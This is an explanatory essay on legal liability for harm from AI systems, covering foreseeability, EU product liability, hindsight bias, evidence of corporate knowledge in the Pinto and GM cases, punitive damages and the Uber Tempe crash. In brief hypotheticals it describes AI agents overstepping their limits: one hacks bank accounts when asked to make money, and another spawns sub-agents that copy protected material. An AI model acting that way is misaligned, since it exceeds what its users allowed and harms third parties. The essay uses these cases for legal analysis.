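American courts have occasionally shifted the burden of proof to a defendant whose conduct made the evidence hard to obtain. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard, so no trained witness could explain how it happened. California's Supreme Court required the motel to prove that the lack of a lifeguard had not caused the deaths.

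Abungu would change only the duty stage, and only where an AI agent causes personal injury and the victim sues its developer. Judges would then treat any personal injury from the agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) as foreseeable. In the example of the agent that wrongly moves a cardiac patient down a surgery list, the developer could argue that the error came from an unforeseeable interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data. In a state like New York, that argument might end the case before trial. Under the proposal, the judge would find a duty, and a jury would then decide whether the developer had been careless and whether the death was closely enough related to the risk.

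The claim that opacity is a choice is only partly convincing. A decision tree may be able to sort emergency patients, so someone who picks an opaque model for that job has chosen opacity. But no decision tree can do everything a general-purpose agent does, so the developer of an agent can only choose whether to release it. Holding the developer responsible for that choice is closer to strict liability than to negligence. Abungu accepts that many of the usual arguments for strict liability apply here too.

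Other scholars reach similar conclusions by different routes. Gabriel Weil proposes a broad test for proximate cause, which would require only that the developer could have anticipated the general risk. Weil reasons from incentives, holding that developers should pay for the risks they impose on other people. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability addresses this problem directly. For Weil, though, a broad test would not go far enough. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of a longer article, names the need to prove negligence as one of current law's main failings. Maarten Herbosch relies on economic analysis and is more satisfied with negligence. Herbosch thinks it is enough that a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm, and that courts need only adjust the existing rules.

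### The case for a narrower test

Broad categories of harm are dangerous because they have no natural limit. "An AI agent may injure someone" is true of every agent ever released, so a court that accepts this description will find every injury foreseeable. Proximate cause is meant to stop liability from extending to every remote consequence of an act. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges already find ways to limit liability when they consider it "enormous" or "indeterminate", and one popular model could injure people in thousands of unrelated ways.

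A broad test can also be unfair to a developer whose system fails in a new way. Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating argue that a duty to prevent injuries, foreseeable or not, demands more of people than is reasonable. It is also unlikely to make anyone more careful, because developers cannot guard against a danger they cannot anticipate. Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland argue that if nobody can list the ways an AI system may cause harm, its developers cannot know which tests would be sufficient.

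If "foreseeable" means only that agents sometimes injure people, liability would no longer follow fault. For an incident investigator, this is the most important objection to that definition. A developer that tested its agent for a year and one that did no tests would get the same finding if their agents each injured a patient.

Abungu answers that the jury would still consider foreseeability when deciding breach and proximate cause, so a careful developer could still win. That is a good answer for cases that reach a verdict, but most viable claims settle first, as van der Merwe and colleagues observe. A developer that would have won at trial may pay to avoid one, so a proposal that makes cases harder to dismiss will also lead more developers who did nothing wrong to settle. Abungu also says that easier claims would encourage general caution, such as the use of more transparent models. They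 might, but there is no evidence yet of how large the effect would be.

Courts can reasonably use broad categories to decide who may sue, but these are too crude to establish whether a developer was careless. To establish that, a court needs to name a precaution and ask what harm it would have prevented, as in the calculation about the triage model. A plaintiff who cannot name a precaution has shown that AI is risky, but not that the developer was negligent.

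### Frontier models and the tests nobody ran

Third parties can also misuse the most advanced general-purpose models. Courts often refuse to hold a company liable for what a criminal did with its product if the company could not have foreseen it. Van der Merwe and colleagues think developers will find it hard to argue that they could not have foreseen such misuse, since many experts and many of the companies themselves have publicly warned that criminals could misuse AI, for example to carry out cyberattacks.

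Van der Merwe and colleagues are less confident about what courts will do. Judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair, and some have protected gun manufacturers from claims over misuse that everyone could foresee. States could split over AI in the same way. It is also uncertain how judges will treat cases where a model causes harm while carrying out an innocent request. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer had predicted. Van der Merwe and colleagues think it is at least arguable that the developer could have foreseen this.

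What a developer can foresee also depends on how thoroughly it looks for failures. *The Foreseeability Paradox* (Rane, 2026) argues that ordinary people cannot predict how AI will fail, because it fails in ways that people do not. Developers could discover many of these failures by testing, but they have little incentive to test. Ramakrishnan agrees that the threat of lawsuits can discourage companies from investigating and disclosing new risks, and considers this a strong reason for regulation before release.

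In theory, the rule on constructive knowledge stops a developer from using a skipped obvious test as a defence, but it can be difficult to prove what the test would have shown. An investigator can sometimes run it later, if the developer has kept the version that caused the harm and the test uses only methods available before the launch. If the triage model's old version misses heart attacks in the first hundred records of patients over 80, the developer will find it hard to argue that the failure was undiscoverable. The developer has a much better defence if finding the problem takes a new technique and six months of work.

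Rane would instead have courts presume that AI is less predictable than humans and unsuitable for decisions that could seriously harm people. A developer could rebut these presumptions by publishing a full analysis of its model's behaviour, or by having independent testers examine the model across its actual uses. Judges would also ask whether a person could override the system. This approach would reward companies for examining their models, but a blanket presumption against AI in dangerous work seems too strong for a hospital whose nurses make more mistakes than its model does.

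### Defects that nobody could have discovered

European law on defective products treats ignorance differently. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. Rules on disclosure and presumptions make that proof somewhat easier. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

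The manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge "was not such that the defectiveness could be discovered". Lawyers call this the *development risk defence*. The test is the objective state of knowledge, so what the manufacturer itself knew is irrelevant. If the developer of the triage model had never heard of the problem but other researchers could have found it, the defence would fail.

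In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice considered similar wording in the previous directive, from 1985, and held that knowledge counts only if it was accessible when the product went on sale. The court's adviser gave the example of research published only in Chinese in a local journal in Manchuria, which a European manufacturer might reasonably miss. A paper in an ordinary medical journal a year before the triage model's launch would be accessible even if nobody at the company had read it.

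The text of the defence does not mention the cost of discovery either. Suppose the only test that could have found the defect cost $400,000 and would have prevented an expected loss of $100,000. The developer could reasonably have skipped the test under the Hand formula, but would probably still have to pay under the Directive because the defect was discoverable. A European judgment against a company that relied on this defence may therefore mean only that the company skipped an unreasonably expensive test.

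The Directive refers both to knowledge when the product went on the market and to knowledge while the product remained within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can still send software updates remains in control. The natural reading is that a developer who could not have discovered a defect at launch loses the defence if the defect becomes discoverable while the developer can still update the model. For most AI systems, that could be years after the sale.

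What counts as the defect is less clear when a system behaves unexpectedly. A recital, or explanatory paragraph, in the text published by the Council of the European Union states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". The defence is almost useless if the defect is the general capacity for such behaviour, since every AI developer knows about it, but it could still succeed if the defect is the specific failure. The recital explains how to judge whether a product is defective and does not mention the defence, so developers will have room to argue that the defect is the specific failure.

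Member states can also remove the defence. Any state whose law already excludes it may keep that rule if it notifies the European Commission by 9 December 2026. A state that wants a new exclusion must limit it to specific categories of product, show that it serves the public interest, and keep it proportionate. Under these conditions, a government could perhaps exclude the defence for medical AI, but it could not do so for all products.

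Finland does not allow the defence and plans to keep it that way, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026). The law firm Covington (2025) lists nine states that have opted to keep the defence: Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden. Germany's bill excludes genetic engineering products from the defence, and Hungary limits it for medicines. In June 2026, Faegre Drinker found no significant progress on transposing the directive in 13 states, including France and Spain. The same undiscoverable defect could thus make a developer liable in Finland but not in Sweden, although the developer was no more at fault in Finland.

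### How hindsight distorts the answer

Whichever test applies, the people who judge foreseeability already know what happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how this affects judgment in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Participants read a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas, then estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some were not told the result. Others were told that one of the four outcomes had happened, though not always the true one. Participants who were not told the result put the chance of a British victory at about 34%, while those told that the British had won put it at about 57%. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked participants to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, but knowing it still raised their estimates for that outcome.

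In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested whether hindsight affects judgments of negligence. One group of participants decided whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding at a drawbridge, and 24% thought the risk justified it. A second group learned that the city had not taken the precaution and that a flood had followed, and 57% found the city negligent. A third group also judged the city after the flood, but with an instruction warning them about hindsight. The instruction made no significant difference.

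Even a modest distortion can change the result of the Hand formula in a close case. Suppose the true risk of a death from the triage model was 1 in 400, which makes the expected loss $25,000, less than the $40,000 cost of the test. If hindsight inflates the jury's estimate of the risk by the same proportion as in Fischhoff's experiment, the expected loss rises to about $42,000 and the jury would find the hospital negligent. The proportion may not be the same for such small risks.

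Later research supports the basic finding. A 2004 review by Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies and found a small to moderate effect on average. In 2021 Jieying Chen and colleagues repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found the bias again. Judges may resist it in some tasks. Rachlinski, Chris Guthrie and Andrew Wistrich reported in 2011 that judges who knew a search had found evidence and judges who didn't made similar rulings on whether the police had good grounds for it. Judges have constant practice with that question and detailed precedents to follow, while a jury asked about the risks of an AI agent lacks both.

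A death in an accident is evidence that the system was more dangerous than people had thought, and an engineer should take it into account when deciding whether to keep the system running. But it is a mistake to treat the organisation as if it had this evidence before the launch.

Simple warnings do little to reduce hindsight bias, so investigators need a procedure that makes them consider the alternatives. In a 1988 experiment by Hal Arkes and colleagues, neuropsychologists who had to give a reason each possible diagnosis might be correct showed less of the bias. An investigator could likewise write down why a reasonable hospital might have expected the triage model to work. Investigators could also give outside experts the file as it stood on launch day, without telling them that anyone died, and ask whether they would approve the model.

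Both methods require the investigator to date each piece of knowledge. For the triage model, the published paper counts because it appeared a year before the launch. A nurse's complaint in the second week can show that it was negligent to keep the model running in the third week, but not that it was negligent to launch it. A technical report written after the deaths may explain what went wrong without showing that anyone could have known it earlier. Dates also do not show how important a warning looked at the time. The paper about missed heart attacks may have been one of 300 on medical AI that month, and an investigator who searches for it by name already knows that it mattered.

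## Evidence that an organisation knew of the risk

Foreseeability establishes only that an organisation should have known about a risk. To show that a deployment was knowing, an investigator also has to establish what particular people knew and what they did about it. That takes four findings:

- *Arrival.* Information about the risk reached the organisation before the harm.
- *Understanding.* Somebody with the authority to act on the information grasped how serious it was.
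- *Precaution.* That person could have done something workable to reduce the risk.
- *Choice.* The organisation released the system, or kept it running, anyway.

No statute lists the parts exactly this way, but the definitions of recklessness imply them, and any one can be missing when the others are present. Suppose the report of the hypothetical hospital's failed test sat unread in a manager's inbox. The hospital had the information but nobody understood it, so the hospital was probably only negligent, unless the manager had avoided the report on purpose. Or suppose the managers read the report, had no nurses to spare, and knew that the old system missed even more heart attacks. They understood the risk and had no better option, so launching the model may have been the right decision. And if the managers postponed the launch but a technician switched the model on by mistake, nobody chose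 to run it.

### Grimshaw v. Ford and the famous memo

The American model for proving from a company's own files that it knew of a risk is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, a lawsuit about the Ford Pinto, a cheap small car of the 1970s. In May 1972, a six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns a few days later, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe disfigurement. A jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the California Court of Appeal upheld the reduced sum in 1981.

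The evidence covered all four parts of the test. Ford's crash tests had shown that a bolt head could puncture the Pinto's fuel tank at 21 miles per hour. Engineers reported the results up the chain of command, and a vice president admitted to a colleague that he knew of them. Ford could have fitted a stronger rear structure, a smoother axle and a better bumper, and added more crush space, for a total of $15.30 a car. The plaintiffs presented evidence that these changes would have protected the tank in a crash like this one. Harley Copp, the former executive in charge of crash testing, testified that top management went ahead without such changes to save money.

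The jury also saw a report, exhibit 125, that Ford's engineers had presented to managers in April 1971, six months before Ford built the Grays' car. It recommended waiting until 1976 to fit a protective "flak suit" or a bladder to fuel tanks, which would save $10.9 million in 1974 and 1975. Because the savings would have come in those years, rejecting the delay would probably not have protected a car built in 1971. The report is good evidence that managers knew about the danger and a remedy, but weaker evidence of why this car had no protection.

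Most people who have heard of the Pinto have heard of a different document, an internal Ford cost-benefit analysis that put a dollar value on human life. *Pinto Madness*, a 1977 Mother Jones article published before the trial, said that Ford had waited eight years to improve the car because the analysis had found earlier changes unprofitable. The analysis was real, and it compared a cost of $137 million, at $11 a vehicle, with a benefit of $49.5 million from preventing 180 deaths and 180 serious burns.

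Gary Schwartz, a law professor, rebutted this account in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford's staff wrote the analysis in 1973 to persuade the federal car-safety regulator to drop a proposed rule. It concerned fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and covered every manufacturer's vehicles. It also used the regulator's figure for the value of a life. The analysis cannot explain why the Grays' car lacked protection, because Ford had designed the Pinto years earlier and their crash happened in 1972.

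Historians of the case also dispute how dangerous the Pinto was. Drawing on Schwartz, *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) reports that Pintos had 7.0 fatal accidents with fire a year for every million cars on the road, compared with 7.3 for small cars generally. Another analysis, limited to rear-end crashes with fire, found that the Pinto's death rate was about a fifth higher than that of comparable cars. The appeal court called the Pinto's bumper the flimsiest on any American car, but a prosecution witness in a later trial thought several rivals' bumpers were just as bad. These statistics help show whether the risk was unusual, but they are very little evidence of what the managers believed, because none of them existed when Ford approved the design.

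The appeal court's account also needs careful reading, because a court reviewing a jury's verdict must resolve conflicts in the evidence in favour of the side that won. Ford argued at trial that the other car hit at more than 50 miles per hour, too fast for even the best fuel system of the day to withstand. The jury evidently disagreed, and the court's opinion does not mention the argument.

Schwartz still thought part of the story was true. A better bumper, a smooth axle and reinforcement would have cost about $9 a car, and it is plausible that Ford rejected them because of the cost, knowing that more people would die, which would make it a knowing deployment. This conclusion doesn't depend on the famous memo, whose date and subject don't match the decision. The memo is probably famous because of how people react to a company putting a price on lives.

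By contrast, a criminal jury in Indiana acquitted Ford in March 1980 over the deaths of three young women in a Pinto, according to the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group. The two verdicts are less contradictory than they look. The Indiana charge was that Ford had failed to warn owners or offer repairs in time, a narrower question than whether it should have sold the car, and the judge excluded evidence from the regulator's investigation, including crash tests.

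### How far one document should move an investigator

A document that sounds damning may be almost as common in careful companies as in careless ones. Suppose 1,000 AI companies each had a system that killed someone. At 200 of them, managers were careless, meaning they knew of the danger and had no good reason to accept it. The other 800 were careful. An investigator who knows only this should start with a 20% probability that any one company was careless.

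As an invented example, suppose investigators searching company files would find a memo warning of the danger at 80% of careless companies and 60% of careful ones. They would find that a senior manager had overruled a recommendation to stop the launch at 40% of careless companies and 5% of careful ones.

| What the files contain | Careless companies | Careful companies | Chance that the company was careless |
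|---|---|---|---|
| A warning memo | 160 of 200 | 480 of 800 | 160 in 640, or 25% |
| An overruled recommendation to stop | 80 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 80 in 120, or 67% |

The general method is Bayes' rule. It multiplies the odds before the evidence by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more often the evidence turns up in careless companies than in careful ones:

new odds = old odds × (frequency in careless companies ÷ frequency in careful companies)

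The old odds are 1 to 4. The memo multiplies them by 80 ÷ 60, or about 1.3, which gives 1 to 3. The overruled recommendation multiplies the old odds by 40 ÷ 5, or 8, which gives 2 to 1.

The memo barely matters because careful companies employ people to write such memos. A company with no warnings in its files may have nobody looking for problems. The overruled recommendation matters much more, mainly because careful companies rarely overrule such recommendations. But if the investigator had started with a suspicion of 5%, the same evidence would have raised it to just 30%.

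If investigators find both documents, they can multiply the two ratios to get 73% only if the documents are independent. People who recommend stopping a launch nearly always write down why, so the memo may be part of the same event as the recommendation, in which case the probability stays close to 67%. If the files are complete and contain no overruled recommendation, the probability falls from 20% to about 14%.

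The frequencies also depend on how thoroughly someone searched. A lawyer with five million internal messages to search can find an alarming sentence in almost any company. Investigators should therefore consider how often the same search would find such a sentence in a careful company.

A suspicion of 67% meets the balance of probabilities standard, but probably not the standard of clear and convincing evidence, which American federal judges in one 1982 survey put at about 75% on average. Nobody has measured the real frequencies, so an investigator should distrust any precise result. It is still useful to ask how often a careful company would have produced each document.

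### What each kind of evidence proves

This section lists seven kinds of evidence that come up repeatedly, roughly from weakest to strongest. The ranking is a judgment about typical cases, and a good example of a weaker kind can outweigh a poor example of a stronger one.

*Earlier similar incidents* show that a risk existed, but they are evidence that the organisation knew of it only if somebody reported them to the organisation. The innocent explanation is that the earlier failures had a different cause, or involved a version of the system that the developer had since fixed. Any widely used system will also have some failures, so an investigator should ask whether the earlier incidents share a mechanism with the later one, and whether there were more of them than expected for the number of users.

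*Staff warnings* prove that at least one person saw a danger. They prove that a manager understood it only if the warning reached that manager and made the danger clear. Employees sometimes warn about everything, and some warnings are wrong. A message that "this will hurt someone" is weaker evidence than one that says which patients are at risk, what goes wrong and how often. The manager's reply is often more informative than the warning, because it shows how the manager interpreted it.

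*Failed internal tests* are more precise evidence, and they are usually dated. But testers try to make systems fail, so a failure may only show that they did their job, and the test conditions may have been harsher than normal use. What the organisation did next matters most. According to the California Court of Appeal, car engineers normally redesigned and retested a car after it failed a fuel-system test, but Ford sold the Pinto without doing so. An AI developer has a much stronger defence if it retrained its model and passed a second test than if it lowered the pass mark.

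*Delay after a warning* shows that somebody kept choosing not to act. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) describes how General Motors (GM) handled an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the power and possibly disabling the airbags. In 2005 an engineering manager emailed colleagues that changing the switch would cost 90 cents a vehicle, plus $400,000 for machinery. GM estimated in 2007 that a recall would cost $100 million, and it did not tell the regulator about the defect until February 2014. The law required it to do so within five days of finding a safety defect.

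Organisations usually defend a delay by saying that engineers needed time to find the cause, or that a hurried repair might have done more harm. That can explain a delay of months, but it is hard to see how it could explain seven years. The defence is also weaker for many AI systems than for cars, because a developer that hosts its own model can often switch off a feature the same day, whereas GM's first notice covered 619,122 cars that had to go to a workshop.

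Viscusi also compares the cost of the recall with the value of preventing the deaths, which bears on whether the precaution was reasonable. GM linked 13 deaths to the switch, and the US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at $9.1 million. The total, $118 million, exceeds the estimated cost of the recall. Viscusi acknowledges that the calculation relies on hindsight, since nobody in 2007 knew the final number of deaths.

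*Removal of a safeguard* is almost enough by itself to show that a precaution was available, because the organisation already had it. It also shows that someone made a decision. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, describe a hypothetical lawsuit over an app whose filters and usage limits exist but are off by default, because the company's data showed that visible safeguards reduced engagement. The three, who are lawyers at BakerHostetler, a firm that defends companies, expect the plaintiffs to rely on internal emails and on experiments comparing versions of the app. They call the decision commercially rational but warn that it would look "ominous" in court.

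Developers sometimes have good reasons to remove a safeguard. A filter that blocks suicidal users from finding a helpline, for example, is worse than no filter. The record of the change should show which problem the team was trying to solve and whether anyone checked what the safeguard had been preventing. If engagement is the only measurement in the record, it is much harder to believe that the team had a good reason.

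*Concealment* is hard to interpret as evidence of knowledge because so much depends on when it happened. A company that hides a test result from its customers before anyone has been hurt must have understood that the result mattered. If it hides the same result after a death, it may have discovered the result only that week. Companies also withhold information to protect trade secrets or patients' privacy, or on their lawyers' advice, but none of these reasons justifies giving a regulator a false answer.

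A confidential GM memo told staff to avoid words such as "defect", "safety" and "serious" in reports, along with "deathtrap" and "you're toast". GM officials also classed the ignition switch as a matter of "convenience". The memo applied to every product, so it does not show that anyone knew about the switch. Some of the forbidden words really were exaggerations, so the memo was not necessarily a cover-up either. It mainly affects an investigation by making the other documents less reliable, since engineers who may not write "safety" can't leave a clear record that they were worried about it.

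An *overruled recommendation to delay* is usually the best evidence, because it can prove all four parts together. Somebody described the risk, addressed a person who could act, proposed a precaution that the organisation could carry out, and was overruled. The innocent explanation is that the manager honestly disagreed. The recommender may have asked for a delay before every launch, or the manager may have had other results that pointed the other way. Delay can also lead to deaths if the system is better than what it will replace. A manager who decided for such reasons will often have written them down or added conditions to the launch, such as requiring a nurse to check every patient over 80.

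### Knowledge spread across people and companies

People in an organisation rarely all learn of a risk at once, and legal liability often depends on who knew. Under section 3294 of the California Civil Code, a company owes punitive damages for an employee's conduct only if an officer, director or *managing agent* took part in the wrongdoing, authorised it, approved it afterwards, or knowingly employed an unfit person. A managing agent is, broadly, someone whose decisions ultimately determine company policy. *CACI No. 3946. Punitive Damages*, a jury instruction published by Justia, cites authority that plaintiffs must prove this later approval by clear and convincing evidence.

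Job titles do not settle who is a managing agent. In Grimshaw, Ford argued that two engineers who knew about the fuel tank were not managers, because both had told Copp that they were powerless to change the design. The court replied that, if so, someone above them had made the decision. It also quoted a warning that companies should not escape liability by giving crucial policy decisions to employees without managerial titles. Later courts have been stricter about who qualifies. *Court of Appeal vacates punitive damages* (2018), a note by the law firm Horvitz & Levy on *City of Modesto v. Dow*, describes the standard as fairly high. The court in that case set aside punitive damages after a jury had awarded $75 million. At the hypothetical hospital, the doctor who sets triage policy for the whole emergency department might be a managing agent, but the analyst who ran the failed test almost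 certainly is not.

Some courts have let prosecutors prove what a company knew by combining what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, and the bank failed to file the reports the law required. The judge told the jury that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew, and an appeal court upheld the convictions. In a 2010 case about false claims by a government contractor, another federal appeal court refused to let the government prove guilty knowledge by combining facts that different employees held innocently.

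The second court's approach suits an investigation into knowing deployment better. Suppose an analyst at the hospital knew that the model missed heart attacks in elderly patients but thought that a nurse checked every score. An administrator knew that the nurses had stopped checking but thought that the model was reliable. Together they had all the facts, but neither knew that patients were in danger or chose to endanger them. The hospital was very likely negligent in failing to bring these facts together, but it did not knowingly accept the risk.

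Something like this happened at GM. The head of the federal regulator said that GM's engineers, investigators and lawyers had all known about the defect. But the lawyer Anton Valukas, whom GM commissioned to investigate, found that engineers who knew the switch could cut the engine did not realise for years that this also disabled the airbags. If so, "convenience" may have been an honest, badly mistaken label at first, but it became much less excusable once someone at GM had made the connection. Viscusi also describes two habits that helped to stop people at GM from acting on what they knew. In the "GM nod", everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan that nobody intended to carry out, and in the "GM salute", people crossed their arms and pointed at others to show who was responsible.

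Organisations can also avoid knowledge on purpose, which lawyers call *wilful blindness*. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The company in that case had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying.

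Wilful blindness is narrower than failing to look. A hospital may be wilfully blind if it cancels a test of its model on people over 80 because an engineer expects a bad result, but not if it never thought of the test. The best evidence is a change of plan, such as a study that managers stop halfway, an instruction to give the findings only by telephone, or, as in Australia's Robodebt welfare scheme, a legal opinion that officials leave in draft. Cancelling a test can also be innocent, because every organisation has to cancel some. An investigator can check whether the hospital cancelled others that month and whether the money went to something more urgent.

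Knowledge of an AI system's risks is often split between organisations. A developer may know how often its model fails on elderly patients but not that a particular hospital treats mostly elderly people, while the hospital has never seen the failure rate. Och points out in *Negligence & AI* that injured people can sue everyone involved without first identifying the responsible company. They can then use discovery, the compulsory exchange of documents before trial, to find out who had the authority to make decisions and control the risk. Defendants often respond by blaming the company above or below them in the supply chain.

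An investigator should therefore apply the four-part test to each company separately, then look at what information they shared. Ten hospitals might each report one missed heart attack to the developer. Only the developer would then have seen a pattern, and if it kept selling the model without a warning, it may be the only one that deployed the model knowingly. Hospitals that receive a clear warning from the developer and keep using the model in the same way are in a similar position.

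Hiring a contractor does not necessarily protect a company from punitive damages. Horvitz & Levy's *Major v. Western Home* (2009) reports that a California appeal court upheld punitive damages of about $646,000 against an insurer that had hired an outside firm to process its claims. A hospital that lets a supplier run its triage model and make the safety decisions could face a similar argument.

Investigators may find even less evidence of knowledge when an AI agent causes the harm. In an example from Mukherjee and Chang, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates further agents that copy protected material on a vast scale. Such a general request is not evidence that the user knew about the copying or was wilfully blind to it. The developer can also point out that its product has many lawful uses. Unless the user or developer had seen the agent do this before,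 investigators will probably find negligence or no fault.

### Two tests for punitive damages

American civil courts most often have to separate carelessness from something worse when they consider punitive damages. California Civil Code section 3294 requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice covers either conduct intended to injure or despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's rights or safety. Fraud includes intentionally concealing an important fact in order to deprive someone of property or legal rights or to cause injury. A developer that hid a test result from its customers might therefore be accused of both malice and fraud.

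The rule was easier to satisfy when Grimshaw sued. The statute did not yet require the conduct to be despicable, and the appeal court rejected Ford's argument that the jury should have needed clear and convincing evidence. The judges called Ford's conduct "reprehensible in the extreme", so they would presumably have found it despicable too. The higher standard of proof might have mattered more, because much of the evidence about management's reasons was circumstantial or came from Copp, a former employee whose account Ford attacked.

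Florida's test, in *Pleading in civil actions; claim for punitive damages* (Florida Statutes, 2024), also requires clear and convincing evidence, which must show either intentional misconduct or gross negligence. *Intentional misconduct* requires actual knowledge that the conduct was wrong and that injury was highly probable. *Gross negligence* means conduct so reckless or lacking in care that it amounted to "a conscious disregard or indifference" to the life, safety or rights of the people exposed to it. The word "indifference" may cover a company that never tried to find out about a risk, which the California wording covers less clearly.

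Florida is also more flexible about whose fault counts. When an employee's conduct meets either definition, the company may have to pay if it knowingly took part, if its officers, directors or managers knowingly approved, or if its own gross negligence contributed to the injury. The last ground could matter for AI developers. Suppose an engineer at a company with no safety review turns off a safeguard, knowing what will follow, and the executives know nothing about it. California's rule would probably protect the company, but Florida's might not.

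An organisation's knowledge of the risk can also affect the amount of punitive damages. Florida's statute, as published by FindLaw, normally caps them at three times the compensation or $500,000, whichever is greater. The cap rises to four times the compensation or $2 million if the defendant was motivated solely by unreasonable financial gain and a managing agent, director, officer or other policymaker actually knew of the danger and the high likelihood of injury. There is no cap if the defendant specifically intended to harm the claimant and did so.

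If a patient is awarded $100,000 in compensation, proof of actual knowledge and a purely financial motive would therefore raise the maximum from $500,000 to $2 million. But the hospital that ignored its failed test also wanted faster triage, so its motive would probably not count as "solely" financial, and the lower cap would apply to its patients. The hospital with the memo about its cutoff expected the missed diagnoses, but even it might not have specifically intended to harm anyone.

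A Florida plaintiff cannot claim punitive damages without first showing a reasonable basis for them in the evidence. The early exchange of documents is therefore unusually important, because an injured person seldom has a company's test results when the case begins. A federal jury in Miami nevertheless awarded punitive damages against Tesla in 2025 over a fatal crash involving Autopilot. Juries are not told about Florida's caps on punitive damages, so they may award far more than the law allows.

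### Why people call a side effect deliberate

Juries have to apply these definitions, but ordinary people use words like "intentional" differently. *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, showed this in an experiment with 78 people in a Manhattan park. Half read about a company chairman who learns that a new programme will increase profits and harm the environment. He does not care about the environment and starts the programme for the profit. The other half read the same story, except that the programme would help the environment.

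Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who read about the benefit said he had helped it intentionally. The chairman had the same knowledge and motive in both stories and was equally indifferent to the side effect. Knobe found a similar gap, 77% against 30%, with a story about an army officer who, while trying to capture a hill, sends soldiers into or out of enemy fire.

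The result, now called the *Knobe effect*, has held up unusually well. In *Many Labs 2* (2018), which repeated well-known psychology experiments, Richard Klein and colleagues gave the chairman story to about 8,000 people in many countries and found a larger difference than Knobe had. Legal training does not seem to remove the effect. When Markus Kneer and Sacha Bourgeois-Gironde (2017) gave similar stories to professional judges in France, the judges were also more willing to call a side effect intentional when it was bad, and more so when it was worse.

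Scholars disagree about whether this is a mistake. Some think blame distorts people's judgment of what the chairman intended. Knobe came to think that moral judgment is part of the ordinary concept of acting intentionally, in which case the participants used the word correctly. American tort law gives the participants' answer some support, because the chairman's certainty about the harm could count as intent. Under the Model Penal Code, that answer would be wrong if the crime required purpose.

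In cases about deployment failures, jurors may wrongly judge whether managers acted deliberately by how bad the outcome was. Suppose managers at two hospitals read identical test results and launch the same model with the same indifference, but by luck nobody dies at one of them. Jurors who hear about the deaths at the other may feel sure that its managers acted deliberately, although the managers at both hospitals knew and chose the same things. Hindsight makes the deaths look more predictable, and the Knobe effect makes them look more intended.

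The experiments are limited as evidence about trials, and their percentages should not be read as predictions of how juries will vote. Participants read a few sentences, without a judge's instructions or any discussion. The chairman is certain of the harm and says that it does not matter, whereas real managers mostly face a probability of harm and say that they care.

A court can reduce the problem by avoiding the word and asking jurors to decide instead whether a named manager had read the test report before the launch, what the manager could have done about it, and why the manager went ahead. This is only a partial remedy, because James Beebe and Wesley Buckwalter reported in 2010 that people were also more likely to say that the chairman *knew* about the side effect when it was harmful. A finding that a manager knew should therefore rest on evidence that would be the same if nobody had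 been hurt, such as a dated reply to the test report.

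## Crashes involving automated driving: Uber, Cruise and Tesla

The hypothetical hospital's records always contained the facts the argument needed. Real investigators have only the evidence they can obtain, and they answer only the question their mandate sets. Crashes of automated cars show how much these limits matter, because the cars record a lot of data and because a safety agency, a company's own law firm, federal prosecutors and a jury have all examined the crashes.

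### Uber in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee, the operator, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents to prevent future ones.

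The Board does not assign fault or legal liability. Its rules describe its investigations as having "no formal issues and no adverse parties", and federal law bars the use of its accident reports in lawsuits for damages over the events they cover. Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transport department took part in the inquiry. Uber gave investigators sensor data, video and internal policies, and replayed the car's view of the crash for them. Uber would have had more reason to withhold evidence if the Board could have fined it.

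The sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away.

| Seconds before impact | What the system took Herzberg for | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | A vehicle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
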